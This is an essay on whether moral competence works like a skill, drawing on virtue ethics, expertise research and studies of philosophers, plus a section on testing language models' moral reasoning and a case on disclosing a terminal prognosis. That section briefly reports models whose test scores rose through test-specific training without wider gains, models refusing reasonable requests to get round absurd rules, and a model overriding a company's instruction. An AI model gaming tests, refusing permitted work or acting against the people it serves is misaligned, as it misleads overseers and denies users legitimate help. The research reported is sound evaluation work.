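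If virtue works like this, few people ever fully attain it. Stichter accepts this and compares morality with driving, where the law expects everyone to be competent but not expert. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez compares it with music, since most people can carry a tune but only those who study reach the highest levels. Both comparisons fit Protagoras's view that everyone has some share of justice, while allowing that some people judge better than others. But much of the research on expertise concerns fields such as chess and firefighting, where, unlike in much of moral life, people can usually find out whether they have succeeded.

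### Whether experts must be able to explain themselves

Annas takes her idea of a skill from Socrates, as Plato presents him in the early dialogues. According to Stichter's *Ethical Expertise* (2006), she thinks that genuine experts can teach what they know, grasp principles that unify their whole field, and use those principles to explain particular decisions. Socrates dismissed cooking as a mere knack because he thought cooks had no such understanding. By this standard, a mechanic who can fix only Toyotas isn't an expert either. Annas admits that many ordinary skills fall short, but says these are not the skills virtue resembles.

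Stichter thinks this gets experts wrong. He prefers the account of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who found that beginners follow rules, whereas experts usually see what to do and often can't explain how they know. One of his examples is a psychiatric nurse with over 15 years' experience, whose clinical judgement doctors and other nurses respected. She said she could recognise psychosis but didn't always know how to justify her verdict to a doctor.

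Something similar happens in code review. Suppose Ruth, who has reviewed code for twenty years, opens a change that stores the end date of each subscription in two places. She sees at once that the design is wrong, but for several minutes she can't say why. Then she realises that somebody will eventually update one date and forget the other, and a customer who has just renewed will get a letter saying her subscription is over.

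On Annas's account, Ruth must be able to give this explanation to count as an expert. On Stichter's, she was already using her expertise when she first saw the fault, provided her first impressions are usually right. He also cites research suggesting that the explanations experts give afterwards often don't describe how they reached their decisions. Ruth's explanation may therefore be a good reason to reject the design without being what made her suspicious.

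Stichter accepts that people demand more explanation in morality than in chess. A chess master who can say only "I saw that it was the right move" remains credible as long as he keeps winning. Morality has no such simple test, people disagree about who the experts are, and lawmakers have to state their rules explicitly. Stichter thinks these are reasons to want people with good moral judgment to explain themselves, but not evidence that people who can't explain their judgments judge badly.

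That seems right about a kind neighbour who always knows when to visit and when to leave people alone. It is less convincing when people disagree. If Ruth's colleagues doubt her first impression, they can wait and see whether the dates diverge. If Clara says only that she can see Leo's lie was wrong, she gives David, who sees nothing wrong with it, no reason to consider. Kilov and colleagues count explaining why a feature matters as one of the abilities that make up moral competence, so by their definition the neighbour has much of it but not all. *Knowing more than we can tell* (2017) defends a position between those of Annas and Hubert Dreyfus, arguing that good judges understand what they are doing but cannot put all of it into words.

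### Aristotle's objections

Aristotle denies that virtue is a skill, though he often compares the two in *Nicomachean Ethics*, writing that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. One of his reasons is that "in art he who errs willingly is preferable", where "art" means any craft, while in virtue and practical wisdom the reverse is true. A programmer who plants a bug to test reviewers is more skilled than one who writes the same bug unknowingly, but someone who humiliates a friend on purpose is less kind than someone who does it through clumsiness. Practical wisdom, as he defines it, is the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not just one part of it such as health or strength.

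Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, answers with Gary Watson's distinction between being good at tennis and being a good tennis player. A good tennis player is also committed to the game. A chess master who loses on purpose for an illegal betting scheme is more skilled than a weaker player who tries hard and loses, but the weaker player shows more commitment to chess. Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, goes further and counts commitment as part of expertise itself. He imagines a prosecutor who breaks the rules of procedure and causes a mistrial that lets a war criminal go free. Learning that she did it on purpose wouldn't restore our confidence in her expertise.

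These replies show that we judge professionals on more than their technique. But the prosecutor is a persuasive example partly because the moral stakes are high. If a programmer's colleagues learned that she had deliberately written a clumsy function for a puzzle game, they would stop doubting her ability, though they might question her attitude.

Aristotle also thought that a craftsman aims at a product, whereas acting well is an end in itself. A shoe can be good, and a function can sort a list correctly, whatever the maker's reasons. But a person who helps others only to impress them isn't kind. To act as a virtuous person would, people must know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm character.

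However, some skills have no separate product. The philosopher Ernest Sosa points out that we would value a ballerina's performance less if she had made the same movements by accident rather than through skill. Stichter concludes that virtues are like skills of performance. This answers the objection for dancing but not for programming, since people who use a program rarely care how its author came to write it.

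Another reply is that motives matter in skilled work too. Dougherty imagines Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and then telling an interviewer that she doesn't care about tennis and played only for the prize money. He thinks this would count against her as a tennis player, however well she had played. Birondo gives an apparently true example. Before the last game of a season, the basketball player Samuel Dalembert learned that he was 18 rebounds short of a $50,000 bonus. He was averaging 8.6 a game, but he got all 18 by half-time. Birondo thinks that playing well merely for money counts against Dalembert's expertise. But one could equally say that the game proved his skill and cast doubt only on his commitment.

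Some moral successes don't require good motives either. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter observes that a trader who is fair only because it is good for business still treats people fairly. But such a trader lacks the virtue of fairness, whereas a programmer who cares only about her salary may be as skilled as anyone.

Later philosophers have added that people can keep a skill without using it. A programmer can spend a year sailing and still be good at programming, but someone who stops being honest for a year is no longer an honest person. Stichter replies that expertise takes years of commitment to acquire and declines without practice, so nobody can have it without being motivated. Dougherty objects that this makes motivation necessary for acquiring and keeping a skill, but doesn't make it part of the skill. A retired doctor may still know how to treat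 patients, and nobody blames her for no longer doing so.

Dougherty concludes that philosophers should have been comparing virtuous people with good doctors, cobblers and tennis players, not with people who merely know how to practise medicine, make shoes or play tennis. Doctors have a task they are responsible for, and the best of them care about medicine for its own sake. This deals with all three objections, because a good doctor doesn't botch operations on purpose, care only about her fee, or stay at home while her patients wait. But it also means that virtue isn't a skill, because it is more like having a skill, occupying a role that calls for it, and being committed to that role. The analogy is also imperfect, since people can give up being doctors but, as Birondo acknowledges, can't very well give up being human.

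### Judging the ends

Programmers use their skill to achieve goals that a project usually sets for them. Moral competence includes judging whether those goals are worth achieving. Suppose a programmer is brilliant at designing checkout pages that trick customers into paying for subscriptions they don't want. She may be devoted to her work and learn from every failure, and she could keep improving for years without asking whether she should be doing it.

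Stichter uses the similar example of an expert in deceptive advertising. He also imagines a tennis player who stops to help the victims of a car accident, knowing that she will miss her match. She is right to put their lives before tennis, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. He concludes that a skill has an "essentially fixed" end, such as winning the game, and that virtues are skills that must also be guided by practical wisdom about which ends are worth pursuing. He doesn't think this undermines the skill model, because every kind of skill has something that sets it apart. Playing the violin, for instance, is still a skill even though most skills don't involve music.

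Practical wisdom might itself be a skill, as the philosopher Jason Swartwood has argued. Expert firefighters have to balance their own safety against residents' safety and the protection of property, so they too must decide what matters most in a particular situation. Stichter replies that these goals are still fixed, even though there are several. He adds that people need feedback to develop a skill, and that "living well" is too vague a target to provide much. Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, notes that Annas doesn't classify practical wisdom as a skill either.

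Stichter turns instead to the philosopher Susan Wolf, who describes practical wisdom as knowledge of how much different things matter. Knowing the value of safety, for example, partly means knowing what is worth risking it for. People need such knowledge when virtues conflict, as honesty and kindness did when Leo spoke to his grandmother. But Clara and David both think they know which mattered more, and we can't tell from Wolf's account which of them is right.

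Long practice within a moral tradition wouldn't settle the question either. A person can excel by the standards of a corrupt morality, and Stichter gives the example of someone trying to be the best Nazi he can be. He also cites the philosopher Nancy Snow, who argues that false beliefs about women and enslaved African Americans led to mistaken ideas of what virtue was for them. These mistakes often benefited the people who made them.

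So Stichter can call virtues skills without contradicting himself, but doing so explains less than it appears to. If ordinary skills don't include the ability to judge ends, studying them won't show us how people acquire that ability or what makes them good at it.

Birondo doubts that the difference is so sharp. Medicine has a fixed end, health, but a doctor still has to decide what pursuing health means for a particular patient. For Aristotle, human life also has a fixed end, living well, and practical wisdom is partly the ability to work out what that requires in a given situation. Birondo therefore thinks complex expertise already contains a practical intelligence of its own. The same seems true of programming. Maya and Omar's team wants code that people can easily work with, but someone has to decide what this means for a function that can be made quick to read or quick to change, but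 not both.

This is a good reason to reject the picture of experts as people who merely find means to ends that others have specified. But Birondo's main example shows the limits of his reply. He imagines a competent patient, suffering incurably, who asks her doctor to take her off life support. The doctor can't decide what to do by considering health alone, since the patient will not recover either way. The doctor also has to consider how much her suffering and her wishes matter, which are moral questions. Birondo also accepts that a drug cartel's hitmen could have genuine expertise in his sense. The practical intelligence he describes can help people pursue the ends of a practice well even when the practice is evil.

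Dougherty thinks the skill model doesn't need to close this gap. A good tennis player only needs something that corresponds to practical wisdom to be analogous to a virtuous person, and she has it, because she cares about what is good for her as a tennis player and chooses well. Being human can be seen as a role too, with living as its task. But roles can be bad, and Dougherty himself counts "thief" as a role. A thief who asks whether to go on stealing won't find the answer in the demands of being a good thief. For Dougherty, people use practical wisdom to evaluate their roles and fit them together into a life, so on his account too the hardest part of moral competence lies outside ordinary roles.

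Schuster (2023) argues in *The Skill Model* that fixed standards make ordinary skills intelligible. A cook who wants to fry an egg sunny side up knows that the white should be set and the yolk runny. She can tell by looking at the egg whether she has succeeded and what to change next time. She may do this without a recipe, and her judgement may go beyond any rule she could write down, but the standard doesn't depend on her. Schuster uses this to pose a dilemma for a common form of virtue ethics, which holds that an act is right because a virtuous person would do it.

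1. What makes people good at an ordinary skill is that they act in ways that tend to meet standards independent of any expert's judgement.
2. If moral competence is like an ordinary skill, what makes people good at it is that they act in ways that tend to meet moral standards of the same independent kind.
3. But if an act is right because a virtuous person would do it, there are no such independent standards at the centre of morality.
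4. So these virtue ethicists must give up either their account of right action or the skill model.

The argument is compatible with learning by watching experts. A grandmaster's choice may be the best evidence that a chess move is good, but the move is good because it helps to win the game.

The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai thinks ordinary skills are less fixed than this. People who swim for exercise have different goals from people who swim competitively, so swimmers also have to work out what their ends should be. Schuster replies that a beginner who sets out to swim one length and manages it isn't thereby a skilled swimmer, while a chess master who fails to beat a supercomputer may show great skill by lasting 40 moves. We judge both by standards they didn't choose. If people could choose their own moral standards, selfish people could count as virtuous by setting low ones.

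Schuster would rather keep the skill model and accept independent moral standards. This isn't an argument for moral realism, because he counts speaking French as a skill, and its standards depend on the conventions of French speakers, though not on any individual expert. An anti-realist can therefore accept moral standards that are independent of each judge, as long as they aren't independent of everyone's attitudes. But the anti-realist can't say that a good judge's verdict is correct simply because that judge reached it.

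The standards also have to be clear enough for people to learn from what happens. Leo's grandmother died peacefully, which David can take as a sign that Leo judged well. Clara, who thinks his grandmother had a right to the truth, can't learn from her peaceful death whether Leo was right to lie.

### What practice can improve

The skill model is best at explaining how people notice what matters. Aristotle observed that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes time. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light is less useful to a patient than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gives the example of recognising when somebody is only putting on a brave face. People learn this from experience, much as Ruth learned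 to recognise bad designs. Experts also learn to notice when a situation is unfamiliar and they need to slow down, which is similar to recognising when a moral judgement needs more information.

The model also explains how people carry out what they have decided to do. In another of Hursthouse's examples, two rescuers care equally about a child drowning in a fast river. One jumps straight in and can't catch up, while the wiser one runs along the bank and enters the water ahead of the child. The philosopher Robert Roberts thinks that some virtues, such as patience, are partly skills of managing one's impulses. A parent might learn to leave the room before losing her temper.

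Weighing competing considerations is partly a skill. Practice can teach firefighters how much risk a burning building is worth, and programmers how often a team regrets saving time by writing code nobody else can follow. They learn from experience because they already care about the lives, property or time they may lose. Experience helps less when people disagree about how much these things matter.

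Skill also does not explain why people use what they notice for good ends. A con artist may recognise loneliness as quickly as a kind neighbour does, and may be better at knowing what to say. If he stopped cheating lonely people and began visiting them for their own sake, he would have changed his mind about how to use his skill, but he might not need to learn anything new about reading them.

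## How can moral competence be recognised when there are no agreed answers?

People can't tell whether they have become good judges of right and wrong just by counting their successes, because they would first have to decide which of their judgements are right. A con artist soon learns how well he reads lonely people from whether they give him their money. If he gives up fraud and starts asking how he ought to treat them, he will get no such clear results.

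### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with very different views of experts and expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must have reliable signs of what is going on, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. Klein admired fire commanders, who usually think of only one plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if they foresee no problem. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt that he knew each of them well even after statistics from the training school had shown that his predictions were almost worthless.

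Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified a range of signs the nurses had been using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Experts who made long-term political forecasts, by contrast, did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think that history is too irregular for anyone to learn to predict it.

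Running a program meets both conditions almost perfectly. If a function loses every tenth customer, a programmer can count the customers, see the mistake within seconds, change a line and try again. Reviewing a design meets them less well. Designs that store the same date in two places tend to fail in the same way, so Ruth, the experienced reviewer, has a pattern to learn. But the first wrong letter may not go out for a year, and by then she may be working on another project. If the team takes her advice, nobody finds out how the rejected design would have worked.

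People can learn some parts of moral judgement in this way too. Someone who tells a friend a blunt truth sees how the friend takes it and can be gentler next time. But suppose a manager has to decide whether to report an employee who has been cheating on his expenses to pay for his son's medicine. Although she will probably find out whether he loses his job and how the boy gets on, she won't learn from any later event whether mercy should have counted for more than honesty.

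Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was giving them the disease. A father who hits his children for arguing with him may be making a similar mistake. They stop arguing, and he takes this as proof that he was right to hit them.

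Kahneman and Klein also think that most professionals are expert at only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. A hospice nurse could be excellent at telling when a patient is frightened but no better than anyone else at deciding whether to grant a patient's request to die. She might feel equally sure in both cases, because confidence often depends on how neatly the information fits together rather than on how good it is.

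Realists can say that moral situations contain reliable signs, such as suffering and broken promises, and that only the feedback is missing. Anti-realists can suggest that we get feedback by seeing whether people still stand by a decision after living with its results. This would catch some mistakes, but it may miss the father's, because he may look back on his children's upbringing with complete satisfaction.

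### Whether ethicists judge better

Moral philosophers spend years practising on moral questions, so they are obvious people to test. Many rely on intuitions about imaginary cases, and experiments had shown that irrelevant details can change ordinary people's intuitions. Some philosophers replied that nobody had tested trained philosophers, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense. Tobia and colleagues point out that this defense works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to depend on factors irrelevant to the truth.

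In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities to judge imaginary cases, and varied the order from person to person. The cases concerned questions such as whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether bad luck can make an act more blameworthy. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

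Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked the philosophers about general moral principles after they had read the cases. The order of the cases substantially affected which principles they accepted, even though both groups had by then seen the same cases. A philosopher might say that order is sometimes relevant because one case can draw attention to something that matters in the next, but that wouldn't easily explain why the order still had an effect once everyone had seen the same cases.

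*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) reports a second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, of hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with degrees in other subjects. One problem given to participants involved a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Another was a version of a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original puzzle, some people choose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble that might save everyone. Others get the same choice described by how many will die, and they are more willing to gamble.

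The order and wording of the cases influenced the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. The effects were no smaller when people had to wait and were encouraged to think about other versions of the problem, or when they were experts on the issues in question. This is unusually good evidence about moral judgement, because nobody has to know the right answer to see that it shouldn't depend on whether the question gives the number of people who would live or the number who would die. But these were quick answers to a survey, so the findings may not apply to views that a philosopher has spent years defending in print.

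In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked several hundred American professors about matters such as voting, calling their mothers, giving to charity and eating meat. They checked some of the answers against voting records, and sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students to see who replied. Ethicists behaved no better overall than other professors. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields.

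People can judge well and still behave badly, so these results don't show that ethicists judge badly. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). He observes that people who want to behave more ethically don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route. Decent behaviour is therefore also an unreliable guide to who judges well. A kind person may have poor judgement about unfamiliar questions, and an expert on the ethics of meat may still eat beef.

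### Why deferring to a moral expert seems odd

Peter Singer made a well-known case for moral experts in a short 1972 article. Ayer and others had said that moral philosophers had no special authority to tell people how to live. Singer agreed that experts would be unnecessary if being good only meant following a code that everyone already accepted. But people have to work out whether the code is right, and it takes time to gather facts, avoid bad arguments and guard against bias from their own interests. Singer thought that someone who is used to moral arguments and has this time should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

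The experiments suggest that philosophical training gives little protection against some kinds of bias, even when people stop to think. They don't refute Singer, who was writing about conclusions people reach after long study.

Even those who agree with Singer may hesitate to take an expert's word. Suppose David knows everything that happened when Leo lied to his grandmother and still thinks the lie was harmless. Then he hears that a respected ethicist thinks it was wrong, and he changes his mind without asking for her reasons. This seems odd, although it would be normal for him to believe a forecaster who predicted rain. The philosopher Sarah McGrath called this the puzzle of pure moral deference. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, so it should be sensible to believe those people. Anti-realists can explain the oddness by saying that there is no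 fact for the ethicist to know.

McGrath also noticed that anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but we can check an ethicist's record only against our own moral views. This difference helps the realist, because there could be moral experts whom nobody can reliably identify, and it would then be reasonable not to defer to people who merely claim to be experts.

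Alison Hills explains the oddness differently. Even if the ethicist is reliable and David comes to know that the lie was wrong, he won't understand why. He couldn't explain it to Leo, and he wouldn't know what to think if another relative asked whether to hide a diagnosis. Hills argues that people should aim for moral understanding because they need it to do the right thing for the right reasons. Her explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts.

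Programmers have a similar reason not to rely on deference. If Omar drops a design only because Ruth told him to, he may make the same mistake next month. But the team still lets Ruth decide, because keeping the fault out of the software matters more than what Omar learns. The outcome can matter more in moral decisions too. A doctor who knows that she is exhausted and dislikes a patient may do better to follow a trusted colleague's view about whether to continue his treatment. It would be better if she also understood why, but the patient shouldn't have to wait until she does. Hills's account explains well what people miss by deferring, but it doesn't show that they should never defer.

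### Three difficulties in testing language models

Millions of people now get moral advice from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To evaluate that advice, researchers have to decide what makes it good. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for mostly checking whether models match human judgements. A model could match those judgements without responding to anything that matters morally, so Haas and colleagues distinguish competence from performance.

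Imitation is one of three difficulties that Haas and colleagues describe in testing for competence. Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and what experts have written about them. He and his colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer successfully by guessing what people want to hear. Practice on a test can also raise scores without much wider benefit. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits.

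Another difficulty is that many considerations interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie is part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester has to vary both kinds of detail and see which ones change the model's answer. The form of a question can also affect the answer. In one case May and his colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

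The last difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, such as medicine and business. May and his colleagues say that no clever test can remove this problem, and that each culture may need its own tests. May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

### Comparing answers with people's

Kilov and colleagues graded models on the five abilities in their definition of moral competence, from identifying the relevant features of a case to noticing what further information would help. They gave 12 published cases to six models and 22 members of the public, and chose the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each ability. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any ability, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did significantly better on four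 of the five. Its score for identifying relevant features corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

The published cases had made it easy to identify relevant features, because they left out nearly everything irrelevant. For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases that mixed important facts with unimportant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at this, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. The researchers also included answers from nine professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any ability.

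The models in these experiments are now old, and the judges' verdicts were not very reliable. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of judges sided with the majority on each comparison, but with only eight or nine judges per comparison, choosing at random would give about 64%. The judges were also members of the public, and there is no evidence that they had the qualities of Hume's true judges. They may not have recognised what was good about the philosophers' answers, or the philosophers may not have been any better.

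*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, replaces such comparisons with checklists. Philosophers wrote one for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing points that a good analysis should cover, and another language model checks each answer against the list. Even the best models fell well short of full marks. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the test was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. They asked seven models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's essays had earned 71% of the available points, but its checklists captured 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The corresponding figures were 68% and 88% for GPT-5.4, and 72% and 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

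These figures are impressive, but the results for smaller models make them harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's checklist captured 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its essays had earned only about 54%. If a much weaker model can write such a good checklist, the test may mostly measure how many considerations a model can list. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

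Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists didn't follow *MoReBench*'s instruction to write general criteria. When they rewrote the checklists to follow it, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, so some of the models' apparent failures were due to faults in the checklists.

### Testing without an answer key

Lazar thinks researchers shouldn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. They can ask instead whether a model's answers are well reasoned, fall within a socially acceptable range, and fit together. Some of the newest tests look only at how a model's answers relate to each other.

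Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then repeated the cases with distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. A competent judge should list the same features each time. Software scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from completely unrelated cases.

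The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers conclude that the content stayed much the same. This suggests that newer models handle irrelevant detail better than the 2025 results implied, although the earlier study measured whether answers were good and the later one tested only whether they stayed the same. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by giving the same vague answer to everything. A list could also stay very similar while losing its most important feature, such as a patient's refusal of consent.

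A consistent judge should also be able to rank wrongs. If betraying a friend is worse than damaging a temple, and damaging a temple is worse than insulting a teacher, then betraying the friend should be worse than insulting the teacher. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this property, called transitivity, on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models chose the worse of two acts, each violating a different one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. A set had 21 choices, one for each pair of principles. Each model completed six sets in each of two orders, for 60 sets in all.

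In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the model's preferred choices fitted a single ranking. That is far more than chance would produce, since someone who tossed a coin for all 21 choices in a set would get a consistent ranking less than once in 400 sets. The model put a probability of at least 90% on every choice in only 8 of those 36 sets. Wasson and colleagues treat these results as partial and unstable structure.

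The order of the two acts on the page mattered more. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing it changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Order also affected the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies, but the studies are too different to show whether the philosophers or the models were affected more. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. A researcher who saw only the averages would therefore have thought the models far more consistent than they were.

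The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first. A forced choice can also make a reasonable judge look confused. If two wrongs are on a par, in Chang's sense, neither is worse, but the judge still has to pick one. Several such picks could form a circle even though the judge has made no mistake. Parity can't excuse a model that confidently reverses its verdict when the sentences swap order.

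*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes four conditions that a model should meet before anyone asks whether its values are good. Its decisions shouldn't depend on wording. As the stakes rise, its decision may change once but shouldn't change back. It shouldn't decide one way half the time and the other way the rest. And if everyone affected prefers an option and those in charge permit it, the model should choose it. A model that completely fails any one condition gets an overall score of zero.

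The study tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored a factory with a developing chemical leak and had to decide whether to step in without its manager's approval. In another, it had to decide whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Each model made 10,500 decisions. No model met all four conditions in every job, and average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording a case changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by up to 99 percentage points.

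In the third job, a customer asked a financial company how it used personal data, and the company had told the model to send people to a web page instead of answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered, and Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction 85 to 90% of the time. The two models scored 0.81 and 0.80, respectively. Libert and colleagues intended this result, because they wanted a test that doesn't take sides. They also acknowledge that training models to score well might make the models rigid. Someone who finds a case evenly balanced, and so decides differently on different days, would lose points for indecision.

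### Four signs, and how a bad judge could show them

These tests rely on four signs of competence: consistency, sensitivity to relevant changes, good reasons, and agreement with experts. A missing sign can help expose a bad judge, but a bad judge could also show any of the four.

A judge is consistent if the verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test. The researcher worked out a formula from each clinician's diagnoses and applied it to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it treated similar patients alike. But consistency helped only because the clinicians already had some idea of who was ill. When a judge's principles are bad, consistency can do more harm. A magistrate who hangs every child caught stealing bread is consistent,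 and he would do less harm if he spared some of them.

Checking whether judgments change when the relevant facts change can expose blind rule-following. Lazar reports that when people asked for help in getting round a rule, OpenAI's models refused almost as often when the rule was absurd or unjust as when they had good reason to refuse. Claude and Gemini distinguished these cases better. But sensitivity to relevant facts is not enough for moral competence. An interrogator who tortures prisoners may notice the same changes in their fear and pain that a kind person would, and use them to make the suffering worse.

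Good reasons are harder to fake, at least under questioning. If Clara had only copied her view of Leo's lie, she would probably struggle to apply it to a new case. But a skilled defender of slavery in the nineteenth century might have earned most of the points on a checklist by listing the suffering of enslaved people, the owners' legal rights and the risk of disorder, and by answering objections, even though he concluded that slavery should continue.

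Agreement with experts is a useful test of competence when we have other evidence that the experts are good. Researchers who study firefighters often identify the best commanders by asking their colleagues, but Kahneman and Klein require evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects real success, such as fires that spread less far. We have no such evidence for moral experts. In a town where every respected authority approved of burning heretics, a judge who burned them would have agreed with the experts. A reformer who objected would have failed the test, and the objection might also have fallen outside the range of socially acceptable answers.

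The defender of slavery might have shown all four signs if he always gave the same verdict, paid attention to the details of each case and lived among respected people who agreed with him. We can still call him a bad judge for giving so little weight to enslaved people, but only by relying on our own judgement that slavery is wrong.

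## How would one reason through a moral dispute on this model?

If nobody can identify good moral judges without making moral judgements, people who disagree have to start from the judgement they already have. Coding disputes suggest how to begin. A team arguing over a rule can ask separately what the rule causes, what everyone else does, and which ends matter most, and then see what its members still disagree about.

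Suppose Teresa, who is 72, has lung cancer that has spread to her liver. She knows she has cancer, but not that her doctor, Dr Lin, expects her to live about three months. Before the next appointment, Teresa's son Marco asks Dr Lin not to tell her. He says that she would lose hope and die sooner, that in their family the children deal with bad news, and that she deserves some peace. A nurse thinks Teresa has a right to know.

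Whether the news would harm Teresa is a question of effect. How her family handles bad news is partly a question of coordination, and how much her peace of mind matters is a question of priority. The nurse's point about a right may not fit any of these categories.

### How patients fare when they know

Many families share Marco's fears. According to *Prognostic disclosure and quality of life in palliative care*, families in China, Japan, South Korea and Greece have withheld poor prognoses because they thought the truth would discourage hope, cause distress and hasten death.

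When researchers compare patients who know their prognosis with patients who don't, the results depend on how ill the patients are. *To be aware or not to be aware of the prognosis* (Luciani, Veneziani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 studies of anxiety, depression and quality of life. Patients who knew were better off in none of the early-cancer studies, 9% of the advanced-cancer studies and 53% of the terminal-cancer studies. The favourable results came from hospice patients who, on average, were over 65 and lived less than 60 days. Teresa is old enough, but she probably has longer than 60 days. *The associations between prognostic awareness and health-related quality of life* (Ng and Ozdemir, 2023) reviewed 36 studies of advanced cancer. Knowing had no significant link with quality of life 48% of the time and was linked to worse quality of life 40% of the time.

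Pérez-Cruz, San Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*, surveyed 201 palliative care patients in Chile. The half who knew their cancer was incurable were more distressed and depressed. This seems to favour Marco, but it doesn't show that knowing made anyone worse off. The patients who knew were also more likely to feel very sick (34%, compared with 18% of the others), which may help explain both their distress and their knowledge. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that distressed patients may look harder for information, or that doctors may have broken the news badly.

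*Cancer patients' awareness of extent of disease* (Manalo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found no such link among 195 patients in the Philippines after allowing for other differences between them. But only five of the 168 who answered the question knew that their treatment would not cure them, so the study is weak evidence about people who know what Dr Lin knows.

Dr Lin also needs to know what happens when doctors tell patients. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies. Patients understood their situation better if a doctor had discussed it with them, and their relationship with the doctor stayed the same or improved. Depression was lower in some studies, but distress was higher in another. In a study of 590 patients, those who recalled getting an estimate did not die significantly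 sooner than the rest. How doctors speak also seems to matter. In one experiment, women who watched a filmed consultation were less anxious when the doctor promised not to abandon the patient, though about half of them had never had cancer.

Marco has something at stake too. *Family Bereavement Support Interventions in Specialist Adult Palliative Care* cites a survey in which 17.3% of bereaved relatives were depressed if the family had discussed the end of life with staff, compared with 21.6% if it hadn't. But families that are coping well may find these discussions easier.

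Better studies could answer some of these questions, but the most direct experiment would be hard to justify, because researchers would have to withhold the truth from randomly chosen patients. Dr Lin has little reason to think that telling Teresa the truth will shorten her life. She has some reason to expect distress, and good reason to be kind and clear. She can't predict from the averages how Teresa will react.

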